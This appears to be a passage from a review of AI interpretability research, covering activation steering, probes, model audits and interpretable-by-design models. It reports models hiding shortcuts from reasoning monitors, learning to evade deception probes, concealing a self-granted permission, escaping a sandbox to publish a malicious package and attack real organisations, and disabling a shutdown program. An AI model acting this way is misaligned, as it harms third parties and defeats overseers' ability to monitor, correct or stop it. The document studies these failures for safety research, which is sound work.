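The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering. Similarly, the attention patterns in the bracket experiments predicted a rule without causing it. With every method, stronger steering also made the answers less relevant to the request.

AxBench probably understated how well sparse autoencoders can steer a model. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that many features in AxBench had poor labels. They matched features to the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each. On several of the forums they used, these features steered Gemma-2 9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but prompting still did better. They describe feature steering as controlled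 damage to the model, which makes it more useful for research than for products.

A different approach did beat prompting on AxBench's own score. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared a model's activations with and without a steering prompt. The prompt changed some tokens' activations a great deal and barely affected others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount everywhere. They therefore trained a small function to decide how strongly to steer at each token:

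$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot h + c)\,z$$

Here $z$ is the steering direction, and training sets $z$, $w$ and $c$ so that the edited activations match those the prompt would have produced. Applied at every layer, the method scored 0.871 on the smaller Gemma model, against 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 on the larger one, against 1.075. It did not consistently beat prompting at getting the model to follow formatting rules. Gemma-2 9B followed 85.7% of such instructions with prompting alone, 71.9% with the best steering method alone, and 93.1% with a prompt and steering together.

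This lead largely disappears when the comparison includes more side effects. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, measuring mathematics, general knowledge, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more overall damage. Heyman and Vandeputte's method got the concept into answers very effectively, but with a larger loss on the other measures. The ranking depends on how one weighs the side effects, so a company that cares about only a few of them might still prefer steering.

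These benchmarks mostly test whether a model can add something to its answers, which developers train models to do when prompted. The hiring task required a model to ignore something it had already noticed. Prompting may work much less well for this, since a model can't easily report or control every influence on its decision. No study here tests both kinds of task with the same methods, but the contrast suggests that internal edits are most promising for removing an influence that instructions fail to remove.

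### Uneven effects and side effects

A reliable system needs edits that work on individual inputs, not just on average. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers in 2024 found that the effects of steering varied widely between inputs and often pushed the model the wrong way. The effect also shrank when system or user instructions changed. In the experiments of *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of test questions, depending on the kind of prompt used to build the vector.

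An average can hide the questions on which steering moves the model in the wrong direction. If 65 of 100 questions shift two units in the right direction and 35 shift one unit in the wrong direction, the average is still 0.95 units in the right direction. Each shift is a change in the model's preference between two answers, so a small one may not change which answer the user sees. Steering works better when the pairs of contrasting examples all differ in roughly the same direction, which an engineer can check before using the vector.

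Testing a steering setting in advance helps predict its effects on new data, as long as the limit on side effects isn't too strict. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards or away from seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal. For each, Raj chose the setting that changed the behaviour most without lowering any of three benchmark scores by more than a fixed amount, then tried it on new data. The change in behaviour carried over well, with a correlation of 0.945, but the benchmark scores stayed within the limit less reliably. With a limit of 1 percentage point, 37.5% of the settings passed on both behaviour and ability, compared with 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5.

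A setting passes this test only if the pessimistic end of its margin of error is within the limit, so some of the failures at the 1-point limit may come from having too few questions. Some settings that passed still harmed abilities outside the three benchmarks.

Steering can also have unintended effects on other behaviours. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models towards one behaviour at a time and had a language model grade the answers on 67 behaviours. Steering towards each behaviour shifted about 22 to 33 others. The typical shift was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, and the largest in one model exceeded one point. In Gemma-3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

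Comparing the directions for two behaviours gives the same answer whichever one is steered, so it can't predict when steering the first will affect the second differently than the reverse. Ong and colleagues estimated how a change at one layer would reach a later layer, then used probes there to predict its effect on each behaviour. They trained the estimate and the probes on ordinary text, without steering the model. For the side effects they expected to be largest, they correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common outcome. They were worse at predicting the size of the effects. An engineer could use these forecasts to decide which behaviours to test first, but would still need to run the tests.

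### Keeping a model's character stable during training

Developers often fine-tune a model on new data, which can change its character in ways they didn't intend. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used steering directions to detect and prevent such changes in traits including malice, flattery and a tendency to invent facts.

The persona vector method starts from a short description of a trait. As Heyman and Vandeputte describe it, a language model writes 20 questions, along with five instructions that call for the trait and five that call for its opposite. The model under study answers each question ten times under each instruction, giving 1,000 answers of each kind. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations for the two sets of answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents this as a way to monitor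 and control a model's character without retraining.

To check a training set, Chen and colleagues compared each answer $y_i$ in the data with the answer $\hat y_i$ that the model would have given to the same question $x_i$:

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\bar h(x_i, y_i) - \bar h(x_i, \hat y_i)\right)\cdot u$$

Here, $\bar h$ is the average activation over the answer and $u$ is the persona vector. A large positive value means the data will probably push the model towards the trait. The comparison with the model's own answer matters because a question about a crime may produce activations associated with a harmful trait however the model answers it. In real chat data, the method also found suspicious examples that a language model filter had missed. The further a model's activations moved along a persona vector during fine-tuning, the more strongly the model tended to show the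 trait afterwards, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97.

To prevent fine-tuning from shifting a model toward an unwanted trait, the researchers added the trait's vector during training and removed it when training ended. Training changes a model's weights only as far as needed to fit the data, so if the added vector already supplies the flattery in the examples, the weights need to change less. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, both this method and subtracting the vector from the finished model reduced the trait. Subtracting the vector lowered MMLU scores, while adding it during training largely preserved them.

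Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) made the opposite edit in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. One test involved emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They looked for directions that seemed to represent the unwanted concept and projected them out of the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. The model then couldn't use the concept to fit the data, so strengthening it would not reduce the training loss. The method reduced harmful answers about tenfold compared with ordinary fine-tuning, without lowering performance on the coding task.

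Both methods can help when a developer can't easily clean the data, and the finished model runs without any edits. But somebody has to suspect the right trait first, so a persona vector for flattery provides no protection against a change in character that nobody thought to describe. A model might also learn the concept through directions that the researchers didn't remove.

### Internal features as a reward

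Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give answers that receive a high score. This works well for mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is hard to check every fact in a biography. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* (2026) takes the score from the model's own activations. Probes estimate how likely a claim is to be invented, and the model is rewarded for correcting or withdrawing doubtful claims.

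The method can only work if the activations contain information about truth that the model doesn't already use in its answers. The hallucination probes in the previous section suggest that they do. With Gemma-3 12B, the complete system was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original model, and its scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. Training accounts for only part of that reduction, because the probes also helped while the model was running. The main attraction for a company is the lower cost, because the probe replaces a second model that has to search the web.

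A model that withdraws doubtful claims could withdraw true ones too, making it less useful. Standard benchmarks might not reveal this, so a fair test would also count the correct facts left in the answers.

### Whether the signal survives the training

The main objection to rewarding or penalising an internal signal is that the model may learn to change the signal instead of its behaviour. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a similar case involving written reasoning rather than activations. During one training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts act on the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

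Anyone who monitored only the written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. The model could avoid the penalty by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it, so training encouraged both. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the same pattern at OpenAI. A model deliberately penalised for writing about cheating in its reasoning learned to hide its intent and went on cheating.

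A model trained against a probe can likewise stop inventing facts, represent invented facts in a way the probe doesn't recognise, or phrase them so that they look reliable. How easily it learns to hide invented facts in its activations depends partly on the kind of training. If a developer includes the probe's output in the error that training minimises directly, the training algorithm calculates how to change the activations to improve the probe's score. Standard reinforcement learning only makes high-scoring answers more likely, so it puts less direct pressure on the activations behind a given answer.

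The evidence on the reliability of internal signals is mixed. In *RL-Obfuscation* (2025), Gupta and Jenner trained models to evade probes while behaving much as before. The models learned to fool probes that judge each token separately, including similar probes they hadn't been trained against. Probes that used the highest token score in the text, or learned which tokens to give more weight, were much harder to fool.

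*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026) studied a more natural case, in which models could cheat on coding tasks by hardcoding the expected test results. When the researchers penalised answers that a deception probe flagged, some models became honest, and others learned to write justifications for cheating that the probe did not flag. Even without a penalty, the models' activations drifted during reinforcement learning, which made the probe less accurate. A strong penalty and a limit on how far the model could move from its starting point together made models more likely to become honest.

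A developer can run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, so that training can't alter the activations the probe reads. The new model could still learn to write invented claims that the probe misses when the frozen copy processes them. Checking a sample of answers by a method that played no part in training, such as searching the web for the facts, is therefore safer. If the probe flags fewer invented claims but the searches find as many as before, the model has learned to avoid being flagged without inventing less.

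## Auditing models before release and tracing the causes of failures

A model that does well in tests may behave well in general, or only in tests. Auditors use interpretability tools before release partly to tell these two cases apart. After a failure, engineers use the same tools to look for the cause.

### From an odd transcript to a causal test

A white-box audit usually starts when an auditor, either a person or another language model, notices strange behaviour in test transcripts. The auditor looks for features that were unusually active at that moment, then strengthens or suppresses them and runs the test again. If the behaviour changes, the features probably helped to cause it; otherwise, they may only have accompanied it, like the attention patterns in the bracket models.

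Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. An early version of the model inserted code into a file to give itself a permission it lacked, then removed the code and described the removal as tidying up. The transcript looked harmless, but features labelled "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active. A tool that translates activations into text produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection" for this step.

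In another test, the model had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, even though a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. The label alone can't show whether the feature made the action less likely, made it more likely or had no effect. Anthropic did test the causal effect of related directions, which it built from stories about characters who feel particular emotions. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card (the long report a developer publishes with a model), steering towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and steering towards negative ones made them less common.

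The clearest case of a causal test affecting an audit came in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, recounts that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action when it did. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the recognition that a situation is a test, the rate rose to about 8%.

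Anyone who saw only the test scores would have concluded that the problem was gone. The model's true rate could be higher than 8%, because the edit only partly removed the awareness. It could also be lower, because steering has side effects, and a damaged model may misbehave for reasons unrelated to tests. Auditors can check for such side effects by making an edit of the same size in an unrelated direction and seeing whether misbehaviour also rises.

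### Turning activations into sentences

Features and steering vectors take skill to interpret, and an auditor has to know roughly what to look for. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduced a tool that gives its findings in ordinary sentences. It consists of two language models. The first, $V$, turns a list of activations $h$ into a short text, and the second, $R$, tries to reconstruct the activations from that text alone. Training reduces the difference between the original and the reconstruction:

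$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

If the text omits something important, the reconstruction will be poor, so training favours informative text, but the formula doesn't require the text to be true. The two models could develop a private code, or the first could add plausible details that don't harm the reconstruction. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that the explanations became more informative during training on five prediction tasks across three Claude models, which is some evidence that they aren't purely a private code.

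Anthropic used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The model sometimes answered in Russian for no apparent reason, and the auditors used the tool's explanations to find malformed examples in the model's fine-tuning data. This diagnosis is useful because engineers can correct faulty data.

The auditors also used the tool to look for suspicions of being tested that the model never wrote down. On ordinary conversations, which were not tests, the tool flagged evaluation awareness 4% of the time, so that is roughly its false-alarm rate. On 10 of 16 evaluations it flagged awareness more than 5% of the time, and on seven of those ten the model had never mentioned being tested. A rate of 5% is barely distinguishable from 4%, but the readings also moved in the expected direction when the auditors steered the model's awareness or made the tests more realistic.

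### What the Mythos 5.2 audit measured

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, together with Fable 5.2, the same model with stricter safeguards. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the company now includes white-box evidence in its routine audit. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 1 means no sign of awareness, and 2 to 5 means the evidence is weak or the awareness seems unconnected to what the model does. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the awareness to a particular choice.

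The table shows the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more, along with results from a separate test that Help Net Security reports. In that test, Anthropic gave the models more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running programs. The models could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. The last column shows how often they used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

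| Model | Awareness connected to a choice | Went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

A rough check suggests that most of Mythos 5.2's improvement over Mythos 5.1 is real, even if the model sometimes stayed in the sandbox because it suspected a test. Suppose that it was suspicious in 43% of the sandbox scenarios too, and that suspicion prevented every escape in those. All the escapes would then come from the other 57%, at a rate of 3.1/0.57, or about 5.4%. If the model would have escaped equally often in the rest had it not been suspicious, its rate without suspicion would be 5.4%, still far below the 21% of Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 supports the same conclusion, since its awareness score is almost identical to that of Mythos 5.1 but it escaped about one-sixth as often. The check is only rough because the awareness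 scores come from other tests.

cheema's main complaint is that the system card barely indicates how, or how much, evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour. The 43% comes from a judge's reading of internal evidence, not from an experiment. Anthropic ran such an experiment on Sonnet 4.5, suppressing the awareness and counting how many choices changed, but that step is missing here.

Anthropic concluded that the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations was low. Its case also drew on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, and tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), METR and Frontier Design. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi says the company presents its alignment case as a list of changes to the argument for the previous model. Mythos 5.2's stronger ability to act covertly weakened one of the main claims, but not enough, in Anthropic's view, to overturn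 it. thezvi likes the format but fears that a series of small concessions could let the company keep using an argument that is no longer credible. The same could happen with white-box evidence. The awareness score has risen from 32% for Opus 5 to 43%, and it would be more useful in release decisions if the company said in advance what score would cause a delay.

### Looking for flaws that researchers planted

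No one has a complete list of a real model's flaws, so auditors who find none can't tell whether they missed any. Researchers therefore plant a flaw in a model and ask people to look for it without telling them what it is.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. Reinforcement learning often relies on a reward model, a program that scores answers, and such programs have quirks. The researchers had the language model read invented documents about 52 quirks, such as a higher score for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of them and to conceal that it was doing so. It also exploited quirks it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from the reward model.

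Four teams investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the flaw, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and ran behavioural tests. The result therefore shows that access helps auditors, but not how much of the help came from the model's internals.

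A 2026 experiment with natural language autoencoders separates the two advantages. AI agents investigated a model with the same sort of flaw, and those with the autoencoders did better than those with other tools. The agents with autoencoders could trace the flaw to its root cause without access to the training data, *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports, so in this case at least, the model's internals could take the place of the data.

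A broader test was less favourable to white-box methods. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour across 56 models and gave an AI investigator different sets of tools. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with black-box tools, especially those that used another model to generate varied prompts. Some tools that gave good evidence on their own didn't improve the investigator's results, because it didn't use them well.

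The results differ partly because some flaws are easier to provoke than others. If a varied set of prompts triggers the behaviour, an auditor can observe it directly. Examining the model's internals matters more when the model conceals the flaw well or when the auditor needs to know why it occurs. The title of a January 2026 post on Anthropic's research blog, "Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur", is similarly limited to overt saboteurs, and a covert one would be a harder test.

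Planted flaws may also differ from flaws that arise by accident. Brief extra training could leave an unusually distinct trace in the activations, which would make white-box tools look better than they are. The DeepMind team is cautious about deliberately flawed models for this reason, but it still considers searching for planted flaws a worthwhile test of understanding.

### The July 2026 incidents

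On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were attempting exercises that required them to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. They had been told they had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open.

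In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted these statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment.

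In September, Anthropic withdrew this verdict in a longer assessment. It concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote.

Most of the evidence for the new verdict came from experiments on the model's behaviour. The investigators restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited its earlier inputs. Stronger signs that the internet was real made it more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the signs were unambiguous. The investigators also gave individual results from the incident to fresh copies of the model, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to identify the results as coming from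 a real system.

The models' internals contributed less. Anthropic says they "weakly suggested" that some of Mythos 5's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or expressed more confidence than that state indicated. They gave similarly weak evidence that a second model, used for internal research, had explained away evidence in order to continue. For the third, Opus 4.7, the summary of findings lists no evidence from internals. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was allowed. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

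Anthropic would probably have changed its mind without looking inside the models. A separate incident supports this view. The UK's AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in tests, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the rate of attack didn't fall even after AISI edited the model's notes to say that its target was a real person unconnected with the test, and AISI diagnosed "motivated reasoning". It based this diagnosis on the model's behaviour, its answers to questions and its written reasoning.

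The investigations led Anthropic to add tests to its pre-release audit, including an exercise with a misconfigured environment and no permitted solution. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low". The summary of its Mythos 5.1 system card attributes this change to greater uncertainty after the incidents.

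Anthropic could not explain where the biased reasoning came from. It found examples in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as training went on, so the training tasks probably didn't reward it directly. Adding more training tasks aimed at alignment reduced the biased reasoning. OpenAI similarly could not find the exact cause of a drop in one model's work quality.

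Before release, the auditors had identified the right kind of fault but had no warning of how serious it could become. Anthropic's summary of the Mythos 5 system card reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability evidence indicated that it represented these actions as transgressive while taking them. But the auditors had never run an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. White-box tools can only examine a model on the inputs somebody gives it, so they don't make up for a missing test.

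### Reasoning that models do not write down

The September assessment also tested monitors that read a model's chain of thought after the event. They would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor, too, to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

A monitor of this kind has even less evidence to use when a model doesn't write down its reasoning. Anthropic has observed that Mythos 5.2 solves more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier models did, which gives customers quicker and cheaper answers. But a model that can solve a harder problem silently can also work out silently how to get round a restriction, and the transcript would then show only the action. White-box methods can still examine the model's activations in that case,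 but the July incidents showed that the evidence they currently provide is weak.

### Two teams change direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to almost completely reverse-engineer neural networks. Its new "pragmatic" approach is to choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first, whether or not they involve examining the model's internals.

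The main reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 making them reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features. The team could measure its progress, but nobody could say how accurate a reconstruction had to be before it was useful. The team learned much more from practical tests, such as the one in which simple probes recognised harmful prompts better than sparse autoencoders did. It still values sparse autoencoders for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

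The Sonnet 4.5 audit also influenced the team, and its leader, Nanda, opened a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with it. In that audit, simple steering had repaired a broken safety test, and sparse autoencoders had done no better despite years of work on them.

A third case needed no white-box method. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The team read its chain of thought and found that the model was confused about which of two conflicting instructions took priority. They could easily check this explanation by adding one sentence to the prompt that gave shutdown priority, after which the model always complied. The same approach failed with Mythos 5, which kept attacking after the investigators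 clarified the situation, so reading the reasoning and editing the prompt is a good first step but won't always be enough.

Anthropic set out a similar change in a priorities update on 3 December 2026. The company puts monitoring for misalignment that models don't express and finding the root causes of bad behaviour ahead of complete reverse engineering. Both priorities closely match what it lacked that summer, when written reasoning misled its first investigation and its second investigation could not find a root cause.

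Some researchers think the pragmatic approach gives up too much. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that white-box research requires extra work that black-box research avoids, yet has to beat it on the same measures. Projects then survive by improving a score, even if they produce no understanding. The essay argues that natural language autoencoders fail because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced an explanation, and because the tool may invent thoughts the model never had. A commenter on the DeepMind essay objected that great discoveries rarely start from a plan for their use, and asked readers to imagine Newton justifying his work by its practical impact within ten years. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research sometimes produces the largest advances, but argues that the field already has plenty of it.

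In changing direction, researchers are partly admitting that the original aim was too hard. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, says Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. The DeepMind essay says that near-complete reverse engineering still feels far out of reach, though it doesn't rule it out. Not everyone has given up on it. Two months before Anthropic's update, Cammarata argued that neurons are mostly legible. If that holds for the largest models, the aim may have been less hopeless than it looked in 2025.

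Interpretability has also become useful in ways that don't depend on that aim. Auditors have used it to show that a score of 0% was misleading, to trace replies in Russian to faulty data, and to detect suspicions that a model never mentioned. A partial understanding was enough because the auditors could check their findings by steering the model, changing the test or looking at the data. They couldn't check in these ways whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote, and the internal evidence on that question remained weak. A company therefore has reason to expect white-box audits to find and explain some faults that other tests miss, but much less reason to treat an audit that finds no faults as proof that a model will behave well in use.

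## Models built to be interpretable

Auditors have to look for the causes of a failure inside models that nobody designed to be readable. Some researchers would rather constrain a model from the start so that people can follow the steps it takes to reach an answer. The explanation is then part of the computation, so engineers don't have to check separately whether it matches what the model does.

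### Rudin's argument and the price in accuracy

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019). She argued that courts and hospitals should not use an opaque model with a separate explanation attached. In her view, an explanation that matched the model on every input could replace it, but any simpler explanation must be wrong on some inputs, and the people relying on it don't know which ones.

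Rudin also disputed the common belief that readable models are less accurate. Many models often fit the same data about equally well, and she thought at least one would usually be readable. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same case for high-stakes decisions and criticizes most people for never trying to build an interpretable model. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) states the usual view, that rule sets, decision trees and linear models are easy to understand but often less accurate on complex tasks, while deep networks are often more accurate on those tasks but hard to understand.

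Both sides may be right about different kinds of data. Rudin's argument is strongest for tables of records, such as criminal histories or laboratory results, where people understand what every column means. A pixel or a single word means much less by itself, and nobody has written a readable set of rules that can hold a conversation. Researchers who want a readable language model therefore constrain only part of a neural network, or limit how its parts connect.

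### A language model with named concepts

The company Guide Labs took the first of these approaches with Steerling, an 8-billion-parameter language model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026) describes the model. Steerling learns by filling in masked tokens. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill the positions within a block in any order.

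To build a list of concepts, the researchers first had a language model tag 44 million short passages, then grouped the tags into 33,732 named concepts. They trained a smaller model to label the whole training set with these concepts, which range from broad topics to matters of style such as sarcasm. To check that the concepts meant something to people, they showed annotators only the characteristic words of 100 concepts. In 55% of responses, the annotators judged the words to form a recognisable concept, and in 17% they judged them incoherent or noisy.

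Steerling's concept module sits between the last layer of the transformer and the step that scores every possible word. It splits the activations $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

Each named concept $i$ has a learned direction $K_i$ and a strength $k_i$ between 0 and 1. The second sum does the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is what the two sums leave out. A word's score is the dot product of $h$ with that word's direction $W_y$, so each concept contributes exactly $k_i K_i \cdot W_y$ to the score.

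Suppose the concept "financial regulation" has a strength of 0.8 and its direction has a dot product of 2.5 with the word "bank". The concept then adds 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 points to the score of "bank". If "bank" scores 5 in total and its only rival scores 4, the model outputs "bank" 73% of the time. Switching the concept off lowers the score of "bank" to 3 and its probability to 27%, provided the concept doesn't affect the rival. An engineer can calculate this without running the model again.

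The calculation covers only the last step. The 32 layers that determine how strongly each concept is present are an ordinary transformer, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand them. The exact prediction also holds for only one word. If the edit changes that word, the opaque layers process the new text, and the formula can't be used to predict the rest of the answer.

### How Madsen and colleagues score interpretability

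They use four measures. Concept loss is the error in recognising labelled concepts in new text. Independence loss measures how much the named and unnamed parts overlap. Concept contribution is the share of a word's score, ignoring plus and minus signs, that comes from concepts rather than the remainder. Alignment is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the words a concept promotes fit its name.

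| Measure | After main training | After further training on code and mathematics | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Alignment, 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The contribution of 0.893 includes unnamed concepts as well as named ones, so people may be able to read much less than 90% of each prediction. If named concepts supplied 10% of a score, unnamed ones 79% and the remainder 11%, the contribution would still be 0.89. A more useful figure would count only named concepts. Instruction training, which turns the model into something a customer could use, also increased the overlap between the named and unnamed parts.

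### What the constraint costs

Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept module to find out how the design scales. All four interpretability measures improved with more computing power. The module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling, so its size matters less in a large model. The researchers conclude that interpretability imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as models scale.

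The evidence for this conclusion is fairly thin. The training compute listed for the small concept models varies by a factor of only about 31, and Steerling used roughly 250 times the largest amount. Within that range, ten times more compute cut the loss by about 15% for diffusion models with concepts and 11.5% for those without. The researchers attribute the larger improvement to the huge concept list handicapping the smallest concept models, and they expect the difference to fade with size.

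Madsen and colleagues do not state how much higher Steerling's loss is than that of an unconstrained model trained with the same computing power. The gap of 0.11 nats (a unit of loss) that they report is the difference between the loss they forecast, 2.61, and the actual loss, 2.72.

Benchmarks give only a rough idea of how much the concept module reduces Steerling's performance. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven tests, compared with a mean of 57.8% for six open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing. After instruction training it averaged 33.6% on six tests, while five comparable models averaged 45.4%. Those models also learned from different data, so the concept module may account for little or much of the gap.

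One experiment does isolate part of the loss in accuracy. The researchers trained two versions of a smaller model, one of which had no remainder $\varepsilon$ and had to express everything through concepts. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four endings, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with the remainder. Guessing scores 25%, so removing the remainder eliminated almost half of the improvement over guessing, and Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder.

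### How information bypasses the named concepts

Steerling is based on an older design, the concept bottleneck model. Such a model first predicts human concepts, such as the colour of a bird's breast, from its input, and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. An expert who notices a wrong concept can correct it, which should improve the answer. This depends on each concept score containing information only about that concept. Researchers call any other information in the score leakage.

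Leakage can occur through small differences in concept scores. Suppose two species both have a yellow breast, but only one lives near water, and the model has no concept for water. The network can learn to score "yellow breast" at 0.91 for the water bird and 0.99 for the other. A person would read both scores as "yes", but the final step can use the difference to tell the species apart. If an expert corrects 0.91 to 1, the model switches to the wrong species, even though the bird does have a yellow breast.

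*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes leakage to such graded scores, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that a weaker form occurs even when the scores are strictly 0 or 1. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) states that leakage is more likely when the named concepts don't fully describe the task. No list of 33,732 concepts fully describes what determines the next word in a text, so leakage is likely in a language model that relies on one.

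In Steerling, $\varepsilon$ is defined as whatever the other two parts miss, so the three parts always add up to the original activations, and the module blocks no information when the model is in use. (During training, it randomly drops some of the remainder to discourage the model from relying on it.) Information can also leak into the named concepts. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also contains information about gender. The formula would correctly predict how editing this concept changes each word's score, but an engineer who thought they were editing only sports would also be editing gender.

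Their own attempts at editing did not always work as promised. When they subtracted a concept about academic publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because the concept's direction had been suppressing them. They fixed this by lowering only the scores of words that the concept promotes. After the main training run, they also tried to strengthen concepts by adding each concept's direction in earlier layers, but roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the direction was added. The model needed extra training to respond to such steering.

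Researchers disagree about how to handle leakage. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises it during training, and accuracy then rises steadily as a user corrects more concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that a model with an incomplete list of concepts needs the extra information to be accurate, and that corrections still work if each concept's information stays separate and an edit doesn't overwrite the rest. This argument is reasonable for accuracy, but an engineer who deletes a concept to stop a behaviour also needs to know that the extra information doesn't contain a second copy of that concept, and Steerling's rising overlap is a reason to check.

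### Transformers with few connections

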